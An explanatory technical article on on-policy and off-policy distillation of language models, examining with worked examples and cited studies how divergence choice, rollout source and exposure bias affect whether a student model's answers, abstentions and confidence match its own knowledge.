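# On-policy and off-policy distillation, and whether a student model stays aware of what it knows

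## What does it mean for a distilled model to know what it knows?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. When both are large language models, each works by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the tokens written so far, together called the prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. Ordinary training shows a model a single correct token at each position, but a teacher's probabilities can also show which other tokens would have been nearly as good.

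Developers distil models to move a large model's abilities into a smaller one, to merge several specialist models, and to teach behaviour that at first needed extra context in the prompt (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). Small models are cheaper to run and fit on hardware that cannot hold large ones, and distilling them takes much less computation than training them from scratch. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) made models of roughly 4, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, using less than 12% of the computation needed to pre-train the teacher.

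The smaller models also knew less. On a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general and professional knowledge, the chat version of the teacher scored 55%. The students scored 50%, 38% and 26%, in order of size, and guessing at random among the four options would score about 25%. Each student learns to imitate the writing of a model that knows more, so its answers, refusals and stated confidence may fit the teacher's knowledge better than its own.

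Suppose a teacher and a student model are each asked many times for the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, and the teacher names the right town 95% of the time and the student 10%. The teacher should answer, but the student should say that it doesn't know, look the answer up if it has a search tool, or at least present its guess as a guess. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero, answering averages 0.9 points for the teacher and −0.8 for the student. A student that learned the teacher's confidence without learning the fact would confidently name a wrong town 90% of the time. Whether this happens may depend on whether the teacher writes the training text, as in off-policy distillation, or the student writes it and the teacher scores each token, as in on-policy distillation.

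### Measuring the knowledge boundary

A model's knowledge boundary lies between the questions it can answer reliably from its own weights and those it cannot. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes this with a probability threshold between 0.5 and 1. The model knows a fact regardless of the prompt if the right answer's probability exceeds the threshold under every phrasing of the question. The fact is outside the boundary if this happens under no phrasing, and prompt-sensitive if it happens under only some. Because nobody can try every phrasing, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the outward boundary, which testers observe with the phrasings they use, from the parametric boundary, which includes all the knowledge that some phrasing could elicit.

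In practice, researchers ask a model the same question many times and record how often it is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew 30 answers per question and used the share that were correct as the true value of "P(IK)", the probability that "I know".

That share depends on the test as well as on the model. The number of samples matters, since a student with a true rate of 10% will give no right answer in 43% of tests with eight samples, 35% with ten, and 4% with thirty. The decoding settings, which are the software's rules for picking tokens, also matter. Suppose each town is a single token, and the student gives the right town a probability of 10%, one wrong town 40%, and fifty other towns 1% each. Sampling at temperature 1 uses these probabilities unchanged. Temperature 0.5 squares and rescales them,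 which lowers the right town to about 6% and raises the most likely wrong one to 91%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would produce the same wrong town every time.

The effect is large on real questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different prompts per question. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. The model never gave the right answer to 36% of the questions. It answered another 17% correctly only under sampling, so a test using greedy decoding alone would have classed those as unknown too.

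A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it, even over many attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open-weight models. They also trained a classifier to judge candidate answers from the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes before its output. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the opening of the Wikipedia passage it came from, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

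Counting right answers can also overstate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues cite an example from Owain Evans in which a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can score about 75% by picking at random. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the noise in data that teaches models to refuse to such lucky guesses, which put questions near the boundary between known and unknown on the wrong side. One stricter filter keeps only the questions on which ten samples are all right or all wrong. But it would often discard the botanist question, keeping it as unknown for the student only about 35% of the time and as known for the teacher about 60% of the time.

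The observed success rate is the better guide to how a deployed student should behave, because a fact the student never retrieves is of no use to the person asking. Hidden storage matters more for determining whether training has erased anything.

### Three senses of preserving the boundary

Saying that distillation "preserves" a student's knowledge boundary can mean that the facts in the student's weights stay the same, that the student chooses whether to answer, abstain or look something up based on what it has stored, or that its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

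Stored facts are the simplest to test. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) takes facts that the model already recalls reliably, leaves them out of the training data, and tests the model on them again after training. Any drop in accuracy measures forgetting.

Testing how a model chooses whether to answer requires measuring abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, call a question known if the model answered it correctly before training and unknown if it did not. They count how often the retrained model answers known questions correctly, answers them incorrectly or refuses them, and how often it answers or refuses unknown ones. They use these counts to compute one score for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. Their table has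 no entry for questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward, which is reasonable when training only teaches refusal. But distillation may add facts, and a student that still refused the questions it couldn't answer before would score well even if it could now answer some of them. The tester therefore has to measure again, after distillation, which questions the student can answer.

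A training method can pass one of these tests and fail another. A student that has learned to reply "I don't know" to everything may still have every fact it started with, but it is useless. A student that forgets half its facts and refuses exactly the questions about them has lost knowledge, but it still chooses correctly when to answer.

Real models show similar splits between answering a question and reporting whether they know the answer. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when the same question was preceded by "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it admitted ignorance when asked directly but invented a detailed answer to the "do you know" version. Separate mechanisms may explain this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*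 (2026) recounts a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that the mechanism by which a model registers whether it knows an entity appears to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about it. If so, training could change one without changing the other. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) accordingly scores restraint, flat false assertion, and the match between confidence and accuracy separately, where earlier work had reported a single rate of uncertainty.

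### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The crudest check is the overconfidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks more closely. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages those distances with larger bins counting for more:

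ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a student answers twenty questions. It gets nine of the ten familiar ones right and one of the ten that are as obscure as the botanist's birthplace, so its accuracy is 50%. The table compares three ways it might state its confidence. The last column gives the AUROC, the chance that the student states higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

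| Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every question | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4525 | 0.50 |
| 50% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% on familiar, 10% on obscure | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

In the top row, the student has copied the 0.95 confidence that suits its teacher on the obscure question. Each right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the Brier sum and each wrong answer adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, so the average over ten right and ten wrong answers is 0.4525.

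The student that always states 50% has a perfect ECE but doesn't help its user tell good answers from bad. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant forecast can be calibrated but uninformative. The Brier score accounts for this by also rewarding forecasts that separate easy cases from hard ones. Lin and colleagues add that the number and width of the bins can change which method has the lowest ECE, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a student knows the limits of its knowledge.

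### Evidence that models carry signals of their own knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues found that a model does hold information about its own reliability, without which none of this would help. They added an extra output to a 52-billion-parameter model and trained it to predict P(IK) from the question alone. On held-out trivia questions, the predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. They generalized less well to other kinds of task. With training on trivia only, the AUROC fell to 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages of text, and the Brier score rose to 0.431, which is worse than predicting 50% every time.

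Such a predictor may have learned only which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues tried to rule this out with two models of about equal ability but different pre-training data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. They also swapped the training labels between the two and found a small effect suggesting that a model generalises better when trained on labels of what it knows than on labels of what the other model knows. This effect is directly relevant to distillation, where the guidance comes from another model.

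Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) took the objection further in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of a different model reading the same question. Over whole test sets, a model's own states gave little or no consistent advantage. But on factual questions, the two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so one model's success was a good predictor of the other's. On the factual questions where only one was right, a model's own states gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, by around 5%. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

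The teacher and student disagree on the botanist question, so it belongs to the group where a student's own states contain information that another model's states do not. The advantage of using the student's own states is modest, and all the classifiers were much less accurate on these questions than on the full test sets.

A model can also have a signal about what it knows but report it inaccurately. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, yet most still gave higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they could not. Such errors can be easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions,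 but that raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order, largely fixed this.

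## How does training on the teacher's text differ from training on the student's own?

Both kinds of distillation compare the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's at each token in a text, and adjust the student's weights to bring the two closer. In off-policy distillation, the student learns how the teacher continues text the teacher wrote, while in on-policy distillation (OPD) it learns how the teacher would continue text the student wrote, including any mistakes. The names come from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a system's rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the student and the actions are tokens.

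### Off-policy distillation

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained small networks to match all of a larger network's output probabilities, which they called soft targets. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. To give the small probabilities more influence, they raised the temperature of both networks during training and set the student's back to 1 afterwards. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets.

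Each photograph is a separate problem, so it made no difference to the inputs which network was being trained. A language model's output becomes part of its next input. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted the method to translation in two ways. In the word-level version, the student reads a human translation and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The sequence-level version has three steps:

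1. Train a teacher.
2. Have the teacher translate the training set using beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once and returns the one with the highest score.
3. Train the student on those translations as if they were the correct answers, minimizing −Σ log student(token | prefix).

Ideally the student would learn from every possible translation, weighted by the teacher's probability for it. That is infeasible to compute, so Kim and Rush trained the student on a single teacher translation per sentence. This was a rough substitute, since the teacher's greedy translation had an average probability of only 1.3% for German to English. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

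A developer can also sample the teacher's text instead of searching for the most probable text. This matters when the teacher is unsure. Suppose the text so far is "Water freezes at zero degrees", and the teacher gives "Celsius" a probability of 60%, "centigrade" 39% and "Fahrenheit" 1%. Greedy decoding would produce only "Celsius". A hundred samples would contain "Celsius" about sixty times, "centigrade" about thirty-nine times and "Fahrenheit" about once, so a student could learn the teacher's probabilities from enough text alone. Training the student to match the full probabilities teaches it all of this at a single position, without sampling noise, but requires access to the teacher's probabilities and not just its text.

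### On-policy distillation

In OPD, the student first writes a complete answer, called a rollout, and the developer then runs the teacher over it. Because the text already exists, the teacher can process every position in one forward pass (a single run of the network), whereas writing the same text would take one run per token. The pass gives the teacher's probability for each token the student chose and, optionally, for all the alternatives. The training software uses these probabilities to update the student, and the updated student writes the next rollouts.

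The two procedures differ in one line:

```
OFF-POLICY
for each prompt:
    text = teacher.write(prompt)    # usually stored in advance
    loss = mean over t of D(teacher(prefix_t), student(prefix_t))
    update student to lower the loss

ON-POLICY
for each prompt:
    text = student.write(prompt)    # fresh, from the current student
    loss = mean over t of D(teacher(prefix_t), student(prefix_t))
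    update student to lower the loss
```

D is a divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they are identical. Song and Zheng point out that a rollout is strictly on-policy only for the version of the student that wrote it. If a developer stores rollouts and reuses them later, the teacher can score them again, but they still contain an older student's mistakes.

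Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, put both procedures into one objective, which they called generalized knowledge distillation (GKD):

L = (1 − λ) · E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ from a fixed dataset [D(teacher ‖ student)(y | x)] + λ · Eₓ from the dataset, y from the student [D(teacher ‖ student)(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is a text, E is an average, and D(teacher ‖ student)(y | x) is the mean divergence over the tokens of y. The student writes a fraction λ of the training text, so training is entirely off-policy at λ = 0 and entirely on-policy at λ = 1. The developer chooses D separately from λ.

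GKD treats each rollout as fixed when computing an update, so it doesn't account for how changing the student's weights changes what the student will write next. This reduces computation and makes training more stable. The student must already write passable text, or the teacher has nothing useful to score, so Agarwal and colleagues started with students of 77 million to 800 million parameters that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher had about 3 billion. Averaged over student sizes, OPD improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school arithmetic.

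### Forward and reverse KL

The usual choices for D are two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Forward KL = Σ teacher(v) × log [teacher(v) ÷ student(v)]

Reverse KL = Σ student(v) × log [student(v) ÷ teacher(v)]

Both sums run over every token v in the vocabulary. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but small students usually can't, so the choice between the two matters. The table compares two students that each fail to match the teacher in a different way, again using the freezing point of water as the example. Logarithms are natural.

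| | Celsius | centigrade | Fahrenheit | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, even though that student names the wrong scale 30% of the time. The narrow student's forward KL is high because it gives "centigrade" a probability of only 0.01, which adds 0.39 × log(0.39 ÷ 0.01) = 1.43 to the sum. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, because "Fahrenheit" adds 0.30 × log(0.30 ÷ 0.01) = 1.02 to the broad student's sum. Researchers therefore call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in the teacher's probabilities.

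In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) chose reverse KL for this reason. They argued that a small student trained to cover everything a large teacher might write will give too much probability to text the teacher would hardly ever write. But the same narrowing can remove uncertainty that the student should keep. If the teacher's 60% and 39% were for two possible birthplaces of the botanist instead of two names for one temperature scale, the student trained with reverse KL would name one town 98% of the time, even though the teacher was fairly unsure.

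The two divergences also differ in how strongly they correct a given token. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the gradients with respect to each token's logit, the raw score that the software converts into a probability:

Forward KL: student(v) − teacher(v)

Reverse KL: student(v) × (log [student(v) ÷ teacher(v)] − reverse KL)

For the narrow student and "centigrade", the forward-KL gradient is −0.38 and the reverse-KL gradient is −0.04. Training moves against the gradient, so both losses raise the token's score, but forward KL does so about nine times as strongly. The reverse-KL gradient is multiplied by the student's probability for the token, so it has little effect on a token that the student almost never produces, however high the teacher's probability for it.

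Many developers estimate reverse KL from the one token the student wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses log student(token) − log teacher(token) as the penalty. When the broad student writes "Fahrenheit", the penalty is log(0.30 ÷ 0.01) = 3.4. When it writes "Celsius", the penalty is −0.41, which acts as a small reward. The average penalty over everything the student might write at that position is 0.78, the full reverse KL. But a single penalty is a noisy estimate, and as Song and Zheng note, lowering the probability of a bad token doesn't identify which token should replace it. DeepSeek's developers instead compare the student's and teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every position, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits with more stable gradients.

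### Two choices that usually change together

The student learns from the prefixes of text written by either the teacher or the student itself, and the developer chooses a divergence to compare the two models at each prefix. The choices of writer and divergence can be combined in four ways.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher writes, or the text is fixed** | Usual off-policy distillation, including Kim and Rush | Rare outside experiments such as those of Agarwal and colleagues and Piskorz and colleagues |
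| **Student writes** | The basic on-policy loss of Agarwal and colleagues | Usual OPD, including Thinking Machines and *DeepSeek-V4* |

Most comparisons of "off-policy" with "on-policy" distillation compare the top left cell with the bottom right one. These cells differ in both the text and the divergence, so the result can't be attributed to either alone.

Piskorz and colleagues trace the usual pairing of forward KL with the teacher's text, and reverse KL with the student's, to two mathematical conveniences. First, when KL divergence compares the probabilities of whole texts, forward KL is an average over texts the teacher writes and reverse KL is an average over texts the student writes. Second, a single token sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of forward KL, and one sampled from the student gives an unbiased estimate of reverse KL. *DeepSeek-V4* accordingly says that computing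 its reverse-KL loss requires rollouts from the student. But a developer who has both models' probabilities for the full vocabulary at every position, as DeepSeek does, can compute either divergence on any text.

To separate the effects of text source and divergence, Piskorz and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical reasoning, science and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They tested teacher-written and student-written text with both forward and reverse KL, at two learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The best accuracy averaged 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. With forward KL, average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% across both text sources and learning rates. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, and further experiments showed that reverse KL works better on the student's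 text. Under both divergences, students trained on their own text did better on Countdown puzzles harder than those in training, but this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

These results conflict with earlier results from Agarwal and colleagues, who also varied the two choices separately. On summarization, student-written or mixed text consistently beat fixed text under every divergence they tried. On arithmetic, accuracy generally rose with the share of student-written text above 25%. However, the fixed text for arithmetic was about 5,300 worked solutions from an earlier research project, so these experiments did not compare the student's text with text from its own teacher. The best divergence also varied by task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL for training a student to follow general instructions, while blends of the two did best on translation.

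For the student's confidence, the divergence may matter more than the author of the text. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, studied the entropy of the student's next-token probabilities, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. They proved that when training with forward KL has converged,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL,

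with all three averaged over the training text. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher on average. Reverse KL usually has the opposite effect. In their experiments with language models, the lower entropy that people associate with OPD came from reverse KL and not from training on the student's own text. If an OPD student sounds surer than an off-policy one, then, the first thing to check is whether the two had the same divergence. Low entropy is not the same as high stated confidence, though, since a student can be nearly certain to write the words "I'm not sure".

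### Crediting early tokens with later divergence

An early token can look harmless and still lead the student into trouble. Suppose that, when asked about the botanist, the student writes "born in" followed by a wrong town to which it gives 40% probability and the teacher 1%. Both models would readily have written "born in". Scoring each token by log [teacher ÷ student], so that negative numbers are bad, might give:

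| | born | in | wrong town | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate score only | −0.1 | 0 | −3.7 | 0 |
| Immediate score plus all later ones | −3.8 | −3.7 | −3.7 | 0 |

Training on only the immediate scores makes the student less likely to name that town but barely changes its habit of starting a sentence it can't finish correctly. Adding the later scores also makes it less likely to start such a sentence. Reinforcement learning uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to set how much the later scores count. Each token receives its own score, plus γ times the next token's score, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. At γ = 0 only the immediate score counts, and at γ = 1 all later scores count fully.

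Gu and colleagues used full credit. Their objective compares whole texts:

minimize KL(student ‖ teacher) = −E [log (teacher(y | x) ÷ student(y | x))], averaged over texts y that the student writes

Unlike GKD, it takes into account that changing an early token changes which text follows. The gradient is

−E [Σₜ (Rₜ − 1) ∇ log student(tokenₜ | prefixₜ)]

where Rₜ is the sum of the scores from token t to the end of the text.

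Full credit is noisy because a token's total includes the scores of many later tokens that had little to do with that token. To reduce the noise, Gu and colleagues separated out the immediate part of the gradient and computed it exactly over the whole vocabulary. They also divided the sum of later scores by the length of the remaining text, because the plain sum favoured short answers and could teach the student to reply with nothing. Small students also learned to repeat phrases that the teacher scored highly, so the researchers sampled training text from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities. MiniLLM's training text is therefore not purely the student's own, although the paper's title calls the method on-policy.

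Thinking Machines sets the discount to zero. It acknowledges in its post that a higher value is "more mathematically correct" but reports that using one didn't improve performance on its tasks. None of those tasks tested whether a student learns not to start sentences it can't finish.

The post also shows how a teacher scored a student's answer to a question from SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. The task was to work out how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, did the arithmetic and ignored the heat. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, answers the question correctly. It gave the heaviest penalties to tokens that began the phrases leading the student to the wrong answer. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the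 text before it.

Full credit would not have changed the score of that final answer, because no tokens came after it. It would have assigned more of the penalty to the text leading up to the mistake. Under either setting, the teacher's probability measures how well a token continues the student's text, so a false token can score well when it continues a false argument.

### Results in mathematics

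Interest in OPD grew after two results from 2025. The first is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which describes how Qwen's developers trained their smaller models on text from larger ones and then on the smaller models' own rollouts. To test the second stage, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished off-policy distillation and trained one copy with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for the quality of its whole answer, and another with OPD. They used only mathematics and programming questions, and tested both copies on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

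| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| Then OPD | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

OPD scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. Much of this efficiency probably comes from the amount of feedback, because a teacher scores every token while reinforcement learning gives one score for a long answer. The developers also report that OPD raised the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each rise is one more problem out of thirty, though the developers interpret the results as a sign of greater reasoning potential.

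The table compares OPD with reinforcement learning, both starting from the off-policy score in the first row. The developers did not report results for another 1,800 GPU hours of off-policy distillation, so the table doesn't show that training on the student's own text was better than further training on the teacher's. The comparison also assumes that a strong teacher has already been trained.

Thinking Machines tried to fill that gap in its replication. Its researchers first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24. OPD then took it to 70% in about 150 training steps, using roughly 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each. For comparison, they estimated that further off-policy training would have needed about 2 million prompts in total to reach the same score. The saving depends on what one counts:

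- **9 times** less computation if the off-policy answers already exist and cost nothing, even though OPD still has to pay for running its teacher.
- **About 18 times** less in GPU hours, because GPUs can do the teacher's scoring in parallel.
- **About 30 times** less if the developer must also generate the off-policy answers with the teacher.

All three estimates extrapolate a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million, because nobody ran the larger off-policy training. They also assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, though the researchers used Qwen3-8B because it performed slightly better. Qwen3-8B is a finished version of the student's base model, so the student was learning to behave like a model of its own size, and the usual problem of a small student failing to match a large teacher hardly arose.

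The match was closer still in another experiment, where the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning and then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's performance in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken, and by their estimate with 50 to 100 times less computation. It came close even when they trained it on 5,120 rollouts from a single mathematics problem. A student can write thousands of different attempts at one problem, and the teacher's scores on each attempt carry information about how the teacher reasons in general.

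### Who uses it in 2026

By 2026, several developers were using on-policy distillation to merge specialist models. They trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics, programming and conversation, then had one student write rollouts in every area and the matching expert score them.

DeepSeek does this with its domain experts for V4. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five experts, mostly in kinds of programming and computer use. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and its training scores only the tokens the student wrote, although the software could compare the full vocabulary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging one expert in reasoning and computer tasks with another in helpfulness, safety and conversation. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA also uses the method for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with an earlier version of the student as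 the teacher in areas that no specialist covers.

Solar Open 2 is the most relevant case for a student's knowledge of its limits, because its developers merge twelve specialists, including one trained for abstention. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the KL divergence is the whole training objective and that, because it is mode-seeking, it concentrates the student on the teachers' high-confidence continuations. The student's entropy falls during this stage but does not collapse. Whether the abstention specialist's refusals fit the merged student depends on how closely the two models' knowledge matches, so a specialist of the same size and origin should be a better guide than a much larger teacher.

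These developers mostly combine reverse KL with training on the student's text (the bottom right cell of the table), so their success can't show which of the two choices matters. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) tested this more directly, starting every method from the same model. It compared training on the experts' text, matching their full probabilities on that text, having the student continue text the experts had begun, and full OPD. It also tried averaging the experts' weights, which needs no training. Well-tuned off-policy training and weight merging were efficient alternatives to OPD, and the paper questions the benefits developers have reported for OPD.

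## What is exposure bias, and does training on the student's own text cure it?

A student that trains only on its teacher's text learns to continue good prefixes. Once deployed, it must continue its own, which may contain mistakes the teacher would not make. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Song and Zheng give the usual argument for on-policy distillation, which is that a student whose training never includes its own errors will compound them when it generates text.

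Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define exposure bias as a difference between two averages:

Exposure bias = divergence from the teacher on the student's prefixes − divergence from the teacher on the teacher's prefixes

A student has no exposure bias if it copies its teacher equally well on both kinds of prefix, even if it copies the teacher badly on both.

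### How one mistake could lead to many

The standard theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. A program that learns to steer from a good driver sees mostly views from the middle of the road. If it drifts toward the edge, it sees a view it has no example for and may steer even worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare how fast mistakes can grow when the learner only imitates the expert and when it also trains on its own behavior.

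Suppose a student picks a wrong token 1% of the time when continuing the teacher's text, and then writes 100 tokens by itself. If mistakes are independent, the chance of making none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In the other 63% of texts, the student has to continue from a mistake, and pure imitation guarantees nothing about how well it will do so. In the worst case, every token from the first mistake onward is wrong. With an error rate of ε and a length of T, the first mistake falls on token t with probability at most ε and spoils T − t + 1 tokens, so

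expected mistakes ≤ Σₜ ε × (T − t + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) ÷ 2 ≤ εT²

In the example, the sum is 50.5 and the simpler bound, εT², is 100. A text of 100 tokens can't contain more than 100 mistakes, so the simpler bound is uninformative here. If the mistakes are independent, the worst case is about 37. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen whose exact formula gives about 29. Both are far above the one mistake the student would average over 100 tokens of the teacher's text.

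The linear bound starts from the student's error rate on its own text. Let ε now be that rate, and let u be the most that one wrong token can add to the total cost if the teacher writes everything after it. Start with a text that the teacher writes alone, and hand the tokens over to the student one at a time, from first to last. Each handover adds at most u, and only when the student's token differs from the teacher's. On average this happens in a fraction ε of the T handovers, so

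extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

If we measure error by the number of tokens that differ from the teacher's choice, u is 1 and the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If one mistake can ruin the whole text even when the teacher writes the rest, u is 100 and the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100. So the guarantee improves only where the teacher could recover from the student's mistakes.

Ross and colleagues reach the linear bound with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

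1. Record the expert at work and train a learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.
3. Add the expert's answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the learners does nearly as well on its own states as the best single learner, chosen in hindsight, would do on all the states visited. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, unlimited samples in each round and an expert who can answer every query. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the result is only a guide for language models. It also doesn't guarantee that the best learner's error will be 1%. Comparing 100 with 1 assumes that the student can become as accurate on its own text as it was on the teacher's.

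Scheduled sampling, which *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) credits to Bengio and colleagues in 2015, was an early but partial remedy for text models. During training, it replaces some words of the reference prefix with the model's own predictions, and replaces more of them as training goes on. However, the target remains the next word of the reference text. If the reference is "born in Graz in 1821" and the model puts "1821" where "Graz" should be, the targets that follow teach it to write "born in 1821 in 1821". In DAgger and OPD, the expert or teacher responds to what the learner did, so the target changes with the prefix.

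### Evidence that the problem is overstated

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) tested whether a model's errors build up as it writes. The team trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, gave it a prefix of either real text or its own text, and compared the continuations. If mistakes accumulate, the model should do worse after its own text, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer. Real prefixes improved the scores by only about 1%, and the gap showed no clear growth with length. Crowdworkers who rated the continuations saw gaps of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the prefix. When the team shuffled the words of real prefixes, one quality score fell by 6–10%, but the damage faded as the model kept writing, an effect they call self-recovery.

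These scores measure whether text reads well and resembles Wikipedia, so a model could recover its style and still make false claims. In one sample, the model continued its own text about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, by saying that he flew Japanese Zero fighters after the war, which is almost certainly invented. The researchers saw no difference in quality between samples like this and those that followed real text. They also concede that a model that ignored its prefix altogether would pass their test. Their prefixes were at most about 100 tokens long, much shorter than the answers of current reasoning models.

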